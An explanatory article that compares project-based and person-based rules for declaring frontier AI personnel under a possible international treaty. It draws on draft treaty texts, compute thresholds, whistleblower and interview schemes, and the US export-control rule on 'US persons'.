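# Project-based and person-based coverage of frontier AI personnel in treaties

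## What do the two models cover, and why would a treaty list people at all?

Project-based coverage and person-based coverage are two rules for deciding which people a state would have to declare under an international agreement on frontier AI. Under project-based coverage, a state declares people for as long as they work on an AI development effort it has reported. Under person-based coverage, it declares people because of their expertise or past work, wherever they now work. These names are labels for comparison, not established legal terms. No AI treaty contains either rule, and most of the practical experience comes from other fields, chiefly nuclear safeguards and the programmes that followed former weapons scientists.

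### Training runs, verification and declarations

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Developers make such a model from data, algorithms and computing hardware, usually called compute. During the training run, thousands of specialised chips process the data to create the model. Fine-tuning then adjusts its behaviour, and inference is the use of the finished model. Harack, Trager and colleagues estimate in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the largest models of about 2025 took tens of thousands of leading chips and hundreds of millions of dollars to create.

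Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run (FLOP), is the usual measure of the run's size. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, has published a plain-language account of its verification work. The *Summary* calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do. It is imperfect partly because algorithms improve, so a later run can reach the same ability with fewer operations.

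Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Its purpose is to detect and deter violations, and to let a state show its rivals that it is complying. Checking usually starts from a declaration, in which a state formally lists the sites, activities or people that the agreement covers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes one possible system in which developers notify their government or an international body before they train a highly capable model, and the companies that supply the compute confirm the notice before granting access. Such a notice would create a declared project and identify the organisation behind the training run, but naming the individual engineers is a further step that needs its own justification.

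### What people add to chips and data centres

Most thinking about AI verification begins with hardware, for good reasons. Inspectors can find, count and withhold chips, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Harack and colleagues judge that robust governance of personnel is comparatively hard to establish, and they consider monitoring the relevant people "likely infeasible".

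The case for including people anyway rests on how many are involved. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes six largely independent "layers" of verification. Three monitor chips, through features built into the hardware or devices attached to it. The other three depend on the workforce and on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credited 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 credited 529, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini credited 1,254. The companies counted differently, and the figures probably leave out many others who could notice a violation, such as the staff who build and maintain data centres.

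Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes the layer closest to ready. Employees would see, in confidence, some of what their employer had declared, because they cannot report a false declaration without knowing its contents. Verifiers would also meet employees regularly in person, so that a government could not easily silence the employees. Verifiers might offer anonymity or financial rewards as well. The reports would be narrow in scope and not public.

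Interviews work even on people who don't want to disclose anything. Employees who have agreed on a false story may still contradict one another when inspectors question them separately. The parties would agree in advance on which questions inspectors may ask, to protect trade and state secrets. Better lie detectors would make interviews more effective, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them, because governments could abuse the technology.

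National intelligence agencies supply the remaining layer. They use human sources, intercepted communications and cyber operations, and can work without the consent of the state under scrutiny. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than from its own work. But Harack and colleagues point out that a state may keep quiet about a violation it has discovered, because disclosing it could expose its source.

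A list of names would help with all of this, although these layers do not strictly require one. An agreement that lets inspectors interview "anyone in a designated group" needs some way to designate the group, and regular meetings with employees need a register of whom to meet. If a state keeps the list updated, inspectors can also see when people leave or change jobs. Suppose that a declared project has 400 people on its roster, and that 60 of them, most of them specialists in the same technique, leave within three months for jobs that nobody can confirm. They may have founded a company that avoids publicity, or they may have joined a covert project, meaning a development effort that a state or group hides from the verifying body. Inspectors could not prove anything from the departures, but they would know where to direct their next questions.

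Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of personnel measures unclear, since a violator could limit knowledge of the violation to a small, loyal and closely watched team. Harack and colleagues are more pessimistic about high-stakes settings, where a state could keep inspectors away from anyone who had seen a violation. Automation could weaken the measures further, because a project that needs fewer engineers has fewer potential witnesses. The main advantages of personnel measures are that they could be in place sooner than some technical measures and could detect evasion that technical measures miss. Several of the technical layers need years of research before they could withstand a determined state, while interviews and whistleblower programmes need little new technology. Personnel measures can also catch attempts to defeat the technical ones, since somebody has to design the flaw in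 the chip or swap the hardware. If developers learned to spread training over a great many small sites, monitoring of large data centres would miss it, but the scheme would probably need many accomplices who could expose it.

A rival intelligence service could use a list of the people who build a country's best models to decide whom to recruit, hack or threaten. This is an example of the transparency–security trade-off, in which information that proves compliance can also help an adversary. Harack and colleagues raise this concern about the locations and detailed activities of key personnel, but a list of names alone would reveal less.

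### The two models as sets of people

The difference between the models is easiest to see if one writes each as a set of people on a given date, *t*. Let *D*(*t*) be the set of declared projects under way on that date, and let *R*(*p*, *t*) be the roster of project *p*, the list of people working on it. Project-based coverage then gives the set

*P*(*t*) = the union of *R*(*p*, *t*) over every project *p* in *D*(*t*).

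Person-based coverage gives the set

*E*(*t*) = { *x* : person *x* meets the expertise criterion on date *t* },

where the expertise criterion is the agreement's test of knowledge or past work. Membership of *P*(*t*) depends on a state having reported a project and on a person working there that day. Membership of *E*(*t*) does not depend on the current employer at all. If the criterion is past work, anyone who once meets it meets it for life, unless the agreement sets an expiry date, so *E* tends to grow while *P* rises and falls with the number and size of projects. Both sets are worldwide, and a treaty would still have to settle which state declares an engineer who is a citizen of one country and works in another.

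Ana and Ben are hypothetical engineers with equal skill. In March 2027 Ana is working on a declared training run. In October she is teaching at a university and has no part in any declared project. Ben has never joined a declared run. He may have learned his trade at a company whose models were too small to report, or in a covert project.

| Person and date | Project-based coverage | Person-based coverage |
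|---|---|---|
| Ana, March 2027, on a declared run | Yes | Yes |
| Ana, October 2027, at a university | No | Yes |
| Ben, at either date | No | Depends on the expertise criterion |

Whether a person-based list includes Ben depends on its criterion. A test of knowledge would include him, as would a test of past work that counted comparable work anywhere, provided someone knew of his. A test that counted only past work on declared projects would exclude him, and the list would then amount to a project-based list from which nobody is ever removed. Treaty drafters could create a milder version of this by adding a tail period to project-based coverage, so that people stay on the list for a fixed time after leaving a project. With a one-year tail, Ana would still be on the list in October, and Ben would not be on it.

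A project-based list can include people whom a person-based list would not, such as a technician who replaces failed chips or a recruit in her first week. Neither would pass a demanding test of expertise, but both can still notice that a cluster is running an undeclared job. A list designed to track rare knowledge could therefore leave out some useful witnesses.

### Correct lists and complete lists

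A list of people can be incorrect or incomplete. It is incorrect if something in it is false, for example if it places Ana on a declared project that she left in the summer, and incomplete if it omits somebody who belongs on it. Inspectors can test Ana's entry by interviewing her and her colleagues and comparing their answers with payroll and access records. If Ben is missing from the list, they have no entry to test and may have no reason to suspect that he exists.

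A state can credibly account for what a known team does, but it has great difficulty showing that no other team is doing a particular kind of work. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. Honest states face the problem too, because no single piece of evidence can prove that a state has no covert project.

Verifiers have partial remedies. They base their work on declarations, which are finite and specific, and search separately for omissions, partly to discourage them. They can also account for a scarce input, such as advanced chips. If they know roughly how many chips exist and what most of them are used for, the unexplained remainder limits how much hidden activity is possible.

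That last method transfers poorly to people, because chips come from a handful of factories, while universities train new engineers every year and others teach themselves. Part of the logic still applies. Harack and colleagues observe that money and skilled labour committed to known chip factories are not available for secret ones, which allows a rough estimate of how much production could be hidden. Similarly, an expert whom inspectors can confirm is doing declared work full-time has little time for a covert project. But this kind of estimate requires an accurate count of experts, which is what a state would find hardest to prove.

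Under project-based coverage, checking that a declared project's roster is complete is manageable, because the site has access records and the people listed know their coworkers. It is harder to tell whether the state has left out an entire project, along with all its staff. Under person-based coverage, the search is open-ended from the start, because people who meet the criterion may work anywhere, including places that no inspector has a right to enter.

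### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No binding AI treaty requires states to declare personnel, and current diplomacy is not yet that detailed. On 23 November 2026, at the close of a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists elements including common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. Guterres wanted states to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).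 None of these proposals mentions lists of staff, though negotiators could include one under "transparency requirements". Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to handle the follow-up.

In a separate process, the United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for communicating about incidents. The official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe an exchange of views and do not mention inspection. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), the leaders also agreed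 that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither government has explained how that will work. Neither commitment yet includes anything a verifying body could check, such as a roster of personnel.

### Tests for the comparison

No such regime exists, so a comparison of the two models has to rest on how each would perform in likely situations and on precedents from other fields. The first test is resistance to evasion, or how hard a state would find it to staff a covert project without leaving a visible gap. It comes first because a list that a state can easily get around adds little to verification. The second is burden, which includes the work of compiling and updating the list and the intrusion into the lives of the people on it, most of whom will have done nothing wrong. The third is continuity, or whether the verifying body can still find and question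 someone who has left a project. These tests can conflict. A rule that keeps Ana on the list in October improves continuity but adds to the burden, because somebody must now file reports about a university teacher.

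## How would project-based coverage work?

Project-based coverage starts when a developer plans a training run large enough to meet the agreement's trigger. The state declares the project, and the developer files a roster of the people working on it and reports anyone who joins or leaves. Inspectors may interview the people on the roster until the project ends, when their coverage ends too. Most of these steps resemble provisions in a draft treaty or an existing law, but the roster does not, and its details below are a reconstruction of how such a rule might work.

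### The compute trigger

A developer should be able to calculate the trigger for coverage in advance, and an outsider should be able to check it later. Training compute meets both requirements reasonably well. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use it as a proxy in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a full draft treaty written for MIRI. They would have preferred to limit training by what the finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that beforehand.

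The draft by Scher and colleagues requires states to report any training run above 10^22 FLOP before it begins, and inspectors from the United States and China must approve the run in writing. It bans new training above 10^24 FLOP and further training of older models above 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues describe these thresholds as best guesses. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need around a week to perform 10^22 operations. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and would have broken the ban.

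Existing laws set their thresholds much higher, because they regulate the largest developers rather than try to halt progress. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", according to the European Commission's guidelines (2025). California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

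| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Time needed on 16 H100 chips | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement, monitoring | 10^22 | 1 week | Report and approval before training |
| Draft agreement, ban | 10^24 | 2 years | No new training allowed |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 19 years | Notice to the European Commission |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | 190 years | Developer publishes safety information and reports serious incidents |

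The times are scaled up proportionally from the one-week figure. A trigger at 10^22 would produce rosters for many modest projects, while a trigger at 10^26 would limit rosters to developers with very large clusters.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the EU threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The EU amended the AI Act in July, and the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists no change to the threshold. If a treaty's threshold also stayed fixed, the number of rosters would grow as large training runs became routine.

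The timing of the trigger also matters for a roster. The California and New York laws count compute from the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning six months later. The model crosses 10^26 only during the reinforcement learning, by which time some of the people who built it may have left. If the state filed a roster only after the crossing, those people would never appear on it. California's definition avoids the equivalent problem for companies by including any developer that "intends to use" enough compute. A treaty that listed people would need a similar rule, with the declaration due before training starts.

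### What developers declare today

Before a training run, Scher and colleagues would require the state to provide all the training code, access to all the training data and an estimate of the total compute. They do not list staff names as a requirement, but the verifying body may request any further documents about the run, so it could presumably ask who is working on it.

The same draft's rules for chips are much closer to how a roster of people would work. Each state must register its larger chip clusters, including their locations and any available serial numbers, and update the register at least every 90 days. It must also give two weeks' notice of any chip transfer. A roster could be updated on the same 90-day schedule, but advance notice would work poorly for people because an employer may not know that an engineer is about to resign. Requiring a report within a fixed number of days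 after each arrival or departure would be more realistic.

None of the notification and disclosure rules in the three laws requires a developer to file the names of its engineers. In Europe, the European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model qualifies, which does not include a list of the people who trained it.

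California's law defines "covered employee" much more narrowly than a treaty would define a covered person. The term means employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against these employees for reporting a catastrophic danger and must tell them about their rights, but it does not have to tell the state who they are. An engineer whose job is writing training code might fall outside the definition, although other California whistleblower law may still protect her.

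New York comes closest to collecting names. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires developers with annual revenues above $500 million to identify themselves and their major owners, and to supply three contacts who can answer official questions. They must renew this disclosure every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. The state will publish a list of the developers but withhold the contacts' details. This shows that a regulator can keep a public register of organisations alongside a confidential file of individuals. But the individuals are investors and points of contact, so the file would do little to help an inspector find out who had worked on a model.

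### Contributor lists as rosters

Some developers publish a list of contributors with a model, which is the closest thing to an existing roster. Baker and colleagues also counted the smaller group that each company labelled "core" in the three lists already mentioned.

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors | Core share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 | 30% |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 | 42% |
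| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 | 57% |

The spread in the last column suggests that each company defined "core" differently. If a treaty covered only core contributors and let developers decide who they were, OpenAI's roster would have shrunk by more than two-thirds and Google DeepMind's by less than half. The full lists also have gaps. OpenAI's paper thanks Microsoft's cloud business for help with infrastructure but does not appear to name the staff who provided it.

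Even counting the names on one list can be difficult. Scher and colleagues count 559 authors for Llama 3, 30 more than Baker and colleagues did. The difference may be because Baker and colleagues left out external collaborators, and a treaty would have to specify whether a roster includes them. Scher and colleagues also counted 470 contributors to GPT-5, 199 to DeepSeek-V3, 177 to Qwen3 and 168 to Kimi K2. The lists for the last three, all Chinese models, could be shorter because the teams were smaller or the rules about who gets credit were stricter.

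These figures date from 2025 or earlier and do not cover the teams behind the leading models of late 2026. They do give a rough size for a roster, from under 200 people to well over 1,000. Some developers, including Anthropic and xAI, had not published enough detail for Scher and colleagues to count their technical contributors.

Developers publish contributor lists voluntarily, usually once the work is over, to give credit. An inspector using a roster would want to know when each person joined and left, who employs them, what they do, and which code and machines they can use. Payroll and access systems already hold most of this, so the developer would mainly be extracting existing records.

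### What inspectors could do with a roster

The first step would be to check that the roster is accurate. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the claimed employees with publications and social media, testing whether each person has the knowledge their role requires, and checking whether the headcount is normal for that kind of work. If the developer has left people out or sent impostors, others in the group can reveal it. On a project of several hundred people, that risk gives the developer a reason not to cheat.

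The people on the roster could then check the declaration itself, as a whistleblower programme requires. An engineer could read the parts about her own work on a computer supervised by a representative of each side, neither of whom could see the screen. This would prevent the inspectors from seeing the developer's secrets and the developer from seeing which passages she focused on. If every employee's private meeting with the inspectors were the same length, the employer could not use meeting length to identify a whistleblower.

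This procedure is practical for a few hundred people but much less so for a supplier such as TSMC or Amazon's cloud business, each of which has around 100,000 employees. A roster would therefore help inspectors decide whom to interview, but it need not limit who may come forward. The whistleblower protections in Scher and colleagues' draft extend to contractors, suppliers and relatives who assist, and void any confidentiality agreement that would prevent a report. A treaty could combine a roster with these protections by requiring people on the roster to attend interviews and protecting anyone who volunteers information.

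### One run, one family or a whole programme

Coverage ends when the project does, so the treaty must define "project". The narrowest definition is a single training run. Scher and colleagues define a run broadly, as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, and they treat training after the initial phase as a separate run. One model could therefore go through several runs, each with different staff. A wider definition would cover a model family, meaning a large model and the smaller or later versions its developer derives from it. The widest would cover the developer's whole frontier programme, including everyone building its general-purpose models, for as long as the company remained in that business.

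Current laws mix these units. California and New York use the compute used to develop a model to decide whether a developer qualifies, but the safety framework a large developer must publish applies to all its frontier models. Mixing units works well enough for obligations on a company, but for a list of people, the choice of unit changes who is on it and for how long.

Carla, a hypothetical engineer, maintains training software that her company uses for three models. Only the largest, model X, will exceed the trigger. Model Y is a smaller version of X, and model Z is an unrelated system. Carla and 14 colleagues support all three models, while 200 other people work only on X, 80 only on Y and 60 only on Z. The training run for X lasts from January to April 2027.

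| Meaning of "project" | People on the roster | How long Carla is on it |
|---|---|---|
| The training run for X | 215 | January to April |
| The family of X and Y | 295 | Until work on both models ends |
| The whole frontier programme | 355 | As long as she supports the programme |

Under the narrowest definition, Carla drops off the roster in May even though her work has not changed. She would return if a later run crossed the threshold. Under the widest, she stays on the roster, but so do 60 people working on a system that would never have triggered coverage on its own.

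Even the first row assumes that Carla counts as working on X. If she divides her week equally among the three models, a rule that covers only people who spend at least half their time on the declared model would exclude her, even though a change she made could affect the entire run. Covering everyone whose code the run uses would be too broad, since it could include volunteers around the world who wrote a free software library. A better test might be whether someone can alter the code, data or machines that the run depends on. This test would cover both Carla and the technician who replaces failed chips, and access records would provide evidence for it.

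If inspectors interviewed Carla only about X, they would not learn what she knows about what else the software is running, but asking her about everything would force the company to reveal two lawful projects that it had no duty to declare. The parties could agree on a narrow question beyond X, such as whether any other run she supports is likely to exceed the trigger.

### The case for the model, and its built-in limit

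The main attraction of project-based coverage is that nobody has to judge how expert a researcher is. She is listed because a training run of a certain size is under way and she has access to it, and she can understand that reason. If inspectors dispute the list, they can argue about logs and employment records, which is easier than arguing about what someone knows.

A large training run is also fairly easy to notice because of the hardware it needs, but that advantage depends on other parts of the agreement. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that it would be difficult to confirm that no large training run is taking place on known hardware, partly because inspectors may struggle to tell one kind of computation from another. Without reliable monitoring of chips, the trigger would depend largely on the developer's own estimate.

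Project-based coverage also limits intrusion by applying only to a known group, for a known reason and usually for a limited time. Most of the profession is not covered. A researcher whose experiments stay below the threshold never enters the system, which protects her privacy but may leave a gap in the agreement.

Project-based coverage cannot identify people who have worked only on projects the state has not declared. Baker and colleagues list the people likely to know about a hidden data centre, including construction workers, security guards, chip suppliers, finance staff and the engineers who use it. Most of them may never have worked on a declared project.

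The limit is especially problematic in an agreement that prohibits the largest runs. Under Scher and colleagues' thresholds, a state could lawfully declare a run of 10^23 FLOP, and inspectors could meet everyone on it. A run of 10^25 would be illegal, so a state that went ahead would have a strong reason not to declare it. The rosters would then omit the people doing the prohibited work.

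## How would person-based coverage work?

Person-based coverage identifies researchers directly rather than through training runs, so it can include people who have never worked on a declared project. The treaty sets an expertise criterion, and the state or an employer enrols the people who meet it. Those enrolled must report job changes and be available for interviews. The state periodically reviews the list and removes people who no longer belong on it. No existing text sets out this whole procedure. Article IX of Scher and colleagues' draft agreement comes closest, but it deals mainly with who is covered and what inspectors may do.

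### Article IX in two versions

The draft restricts research as well as large training runs, because better algorithms could otherwise offset a limit on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. The restricted topics include better ways of training general-purpose models, ways of training them outside monitored facilities, and advances in AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains unrestricted.

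Under Article IX, each state must have an agency that knows the researchers and organisations working in areas "adjacent" to restricted research. The agency tells them which topics are off limits, penalises violations and runs a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. An international body, the Research Controls division, develops ways to verify the ban. It may arrange interviews with researchers who have "previously worked" on restricted topics or now work in adjacent areas. The United States and China would conduct the interviews, and the researcher's home state could oversee them to prevent misconduct. The division may also monitor these researchers' employment status and place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations.

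These measures are optional, and Article IX does not oblige a state to hand over a list of names, though in practice nobody could monitor the employment of former researchers without one. The national agency must know who currently works in adjacent areas, but interviews and employment monitoring also cover people who have left the field. An engineer who designed training methods until 2026 and now runs a restaurant could be interviewed, yet no agency is explicitly required to know where she is. A treaty that used Article IX as the basis for a list of names would have to extend the agency's duty to people who have left the field.

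A similar treaty text appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. In this version, the treaty's international agency conducts the interviews and supplies the auditors, and Article IX does not mention oversight by the home state. This version also allows monitoring of researchers' "employment status and whereabouts".

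The addition of whereabouts could matter a great deal, but the article does not define the term. If it means the country where someone lives, it fills a gap, since an engineer who moves abroad but keeps the same remote job would have no job change to report. If it means a continuous record of a person's movements, it amounts to surveillance. States would more readily accept a duty to report a change of country than a duty to reveal an address, given the security concern that Harack and colleagues raise about the locations of key personnel.

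### Three kinds of expertise criterion

Article IX's two criteria are past work on restricted topics and present work in adjacent areas. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, adds a broader category of "high-risk researchers", people who are relatively likely to carry out restricted research that matters, for instance because their lawful work resembles it or because they have the relevant expertise and resources. This category could include a self-taught engineer with no relevant job history, whom Article IX might miss.

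Including resources makes the category less stable. Scher cites research finding that developers produced about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. A skilled engineer might therefore become high-risk by renting a few chips and stop being high-risk when the rental ended. An intelligence agency can work with a changing estimate of risk, but people need to know whether a legal duty applies to them.

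| Criterion | Evidence needed | People it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Past work | Employment records, publications, contributor lists, code histories | Those whose earlier work was secret |
| Present adjacent work | Payroll, grants, research plans, visits to the workplace | Experts who have left the field or are between jobs |
| Demonstrated skill | Work samples, technical tests, assessments by peers | Those who hide their ability |

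Past work leaves the best records, at least when the employer kept them and will share them. But which past work counts can change, because the draft treaty allows the Research Controls division to redefine the restricted topics. If the division added a training technique in 2029, someone who published a paper on it in 2024, when such work was lawful and unremarkable, would then have "previously worked" in a restricted topic and could become a covered person without having done anything new.

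Current work in adjacent fields is easier to check, because inspectors can visit the workplace and talk to colleagues, but it is hard to decide which fields count as adjacent. A team that trains models to read medical scans is doing permitted research, but it may find a method that also improves general-purpose models. Counting every such team would extend the list to most of machine learning, while counting only teams already working on general-purpose models would miss people who could switch fields quickly.

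Of the three criteria, demonstrated skill is closest to what the treaty would be meant to track, but it is the hardest to establish. Someone who can design a training method could fail a test on purpose, so a test can confirm that skill but can't rule it out. Assessors would therefore rely heavily on what people had already built, and the skill criterion would often need the same records as the past-work criterion. It would mainly help to identify people who have done good work without a formal career, such as an engineer who published code under her own name.

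### Enrolment and continuing duties

An employer can enrol its current staff, since it knows what they do. The state would have to use publications and grant records to find academics, independent researchers and people out of work. Scher expects that an agreement would also require high-risk individuals and organisations to declare themselves. Self-declaration could bring in people whom employers and the state had missed, but only if they knew about the rule and chose to obey it.

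Each entry could be short. It would need the person's name and a unique identifier, the criterion she meets and the evidence for it, her employer, her country of residence, and the date someone last confirmed these facts. The state should also tell her that she is on the list and how to challenge the entry. Otherwise she could breach a duty to report a new job without knowing the duty existed.

Under a past-work criterion, Ana, the hypothetical engineer who left a declared training run and became a university teacher, would report her new job, perhaps within 30 days. The university would confirm it, and inspectors might interview her once a year. According to Scher, such interviews aim to find out whether a researcher has done restricted research since the restrictions took effect, which is a narrower question than what Ana is working on.

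Scher's catalogue of 28 possible verification measures includes much heavier duties than job reports. High-risk researchers might have to register their research plans in advance and submit results for review before publication. They might also have to use work devices that run monitoring software, or work in secure rooms without their phones. These measures control how someone does research, whereas a job report only helps inspectors keep track of them. A treaty could adopt only the lighter duties, or reserve the heavier ones for people who currently work in adjacent areas, since an engineer who now runs a restaurant has no research plans to register.

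Interviews can leak secrets even when the questions are narrow. Harack and colleagues consider a scheme in which each member of a designated group regularly travels alone to a neutral facility, where she can report a violation. In the most restrictive form, each person would send only a yes or a no, and both sides would see only the combined result. They expect such programmes to be useful for academic research in open societies but not for militaries or secret government projects, so the scheme would work better for Ana than for someone who had moved to a defence laboratory.

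### Review and removal

Reviewers would correct mistakes, such as confusing two researchers with the same name, and check whether each person still met the criterion. Article IX has no review schedule and no procedure for leaving the list. If the criterion is present work, a person comes off the list once inspectors confirm that she has changed fields. Past work doesn't change, so a treaty that lists people for it needs some other reason to release them.

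The most obvious reason to remove people from coverage after some time is that their knowledge goes out of date. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the methods an engineer knew in 2026 will need 27 times as much compute in 2029 as the newest methods. She could catch up by reading published work, but she would have lost some of her advantage. This reasoning fails if the treaty stops algorithmic research, because there would be few newer methods and people who had worked at the frontier before the ban would stay close to it.

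### Which state declares a mobile researcher?

Suppose Farah is a Kenyan citizen who lives in Portugal and works remotely for a Canadian company. The draft does not settle which of the three countries should declare her. Article IX refers to "domestic researchers" and a researcher's "home state" but defines neither term.

The neighbouring Article VIII, which deals with a similar case, forbids states to assist prohibited research, including by funding, hosting or supervising it. Scher and colleagues explain that this covers a company in one jurisdiction that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. Each state has to stop the part that happens on its territory. Shared responsibility suits a prohibition, because three states can all forbid the same project, but it suits a list less well. Farah might be listed three times under different spellings of her name, or not at all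 because each government expected another to declare her.

The most practical rule would give the main duty to the country of residence. Portugal knows where Farah lives and can require her to attend an interview. Canada would require her employer to report the contract, so inspectors could use her identifier to match the two records. Kenya may know nothing about her work, so it would have to declare her only if she lived in a country outside the treaty. If Farah moved to Japan, Portugal would report her departure and Japan would report her arrival. If the arrival report was missing, inspectors would ask where she had gone.

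This arrangement would still have gaps. If Canada had not joined the treaty, inspectors would depend on Farah's own account of her job. If she lived in a country outside the treaty, Kenya could order her to report but might be unable to make her comply.

### The US-persons rule

United States export regulations already restrict what "US persons" may do for certain foreign weapons programmes. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Activities of U.S. and foreign persons subject to the EAR* applies these restrictions to them "wherever located". In October 2022 the Commerce Department extended the rule to advanced chips. According to Semiconductor Digest, the rule covers citizens, green card holders and foreign nationals who live in the United States. An American engineer in Shanghai and a Chinese engineer living in Texas are therefore both US persons.

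*Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* (eCFR, current to 13 August 2026) broadly prohibits unlicensed "support" for listed weapons activities, including any job that a person knows may assist one of them. The narrower chip provisions apply to people who authorise, deliver or service certain items for chipmaking in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, but exempt clerical staff. The department usually presumes that it will refuse a licence.

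Even this rule depends partly on the employer. The chip provisions exempt individuals who work for a company headquartered in the United States or certain other listed countries, unless a company from China or another embargoed country owns a majority of it. In the regulation's example, a freelancer may work for an exempt company without a licence but needs one to do the same work for a client based elsewhere. A further chip rule took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists no change to the restrictions on US persons among the rule's main changes.

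Evidence of the 2022 extension's effects comes mostly from press reports and company filings. The Wall Street Journal found at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies, according to Geek News Central's *American Executives Working in China Affected by U.S. Chip Restrictions* (2022). Gordon (2022) wrote in Fortune that the rule could affect hundreds of Chinese-American executives and force some to choose between their job and their citizenship. Others besides executives faced this choice, because some Chinese local governments had hired American professionals as technology consultants, according to RSIS (2022), a Singapore research school.

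The controls on US persons working on semiconductors in China applied only to specified levels of technology, according to The China Project's *Your phones and cars aren't going to work the same* (2022), which corrected some early accounts that claimed all such workers had to resign. TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working* reported that the memory chip company YMTC still asked employees who were US citizens or green card holders to leave, and that the United States later let some Americans stay at Chinese chip companies.

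Two American executives at AMEC, a Shanghai company that makes chipmaking equipment, stopped being "core technical personnel" but remained employees. *China's top chip equipment maker sees two US executives step aside* (Shen) reports that the company cited personal reasons. AMEC's annual reports listed its founder, Gerald Yin, as a US citizen for 2022 and a Chinese citizen for 2024. Caixin Global's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026) links this change to the US rule, but the company did not explain it, according to zhangxinyue (2025). These cases suggest that the rule changed some careers, but they do not show how many people left or whether the departures slowed Chinese chipmaking.

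A treaty on AI personnel could copy the rule's reach across borders, but not the way it identifies people. The United States did not need a list of Americans in Chinese chip plants, because each of them had to work out whether the rule applied and request a licence. A passport or residence permit usually shows whether someone is a US person, but no document establishes whether someone is an expert in training AI models. Researchers also cannot give up their knowledge the way Yin gave up citizenship, though they may be able to hide it.

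### Can a state account for the people who matter?

Harack and colleagues also have doubts about close monitoring of personnel. A state could show inspectors its background checks, travel limits and ban on second jobs, and still threaten the same employees in private. Constant monitoring by AI systems might reveal more about the people being watched, but it would not rule out a violation by anyone else, and the records would be an extremely valuable target for spies and hackers. Since cutting-edge AI hardware is far easier to account for than every human who could know a given fact, they suggest that the effort might be better spent monitoring digital systems.

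Scher and colleagues reply, in effect, that a useful list need not include everyone. They argue that top AI researchers are few enough for states to follow a significant fraction of them, and that the group critical to frontier development probably numbers in the hundreds. For chip engineers, who are far more numerous, they suggest that monitoring companies might be cheaper than monitoring individuals.

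A partial list is more useful against rogue companies and private groups than against a state that breaks its own agreement. Suppose that 500 people have the critical skills and that inspectors follow 400 of them. A group that recruited ten of the 500 at random would have less than a one in ten million chance of picking only people whom inspectors do not follow. A private group that cannot see the list might face roughly these odds, although its choices would not be truly random. A government that helped compile the list would know which 100 people were missing and could recruit all ten from among them.

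Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a small project exploring a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. They expect the law to discourage many people, even if no one is following them. Scher informally estimates that criminal penalties would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. If he is right, inspectors could concentrate on the much smaller number of people still willing to take part.

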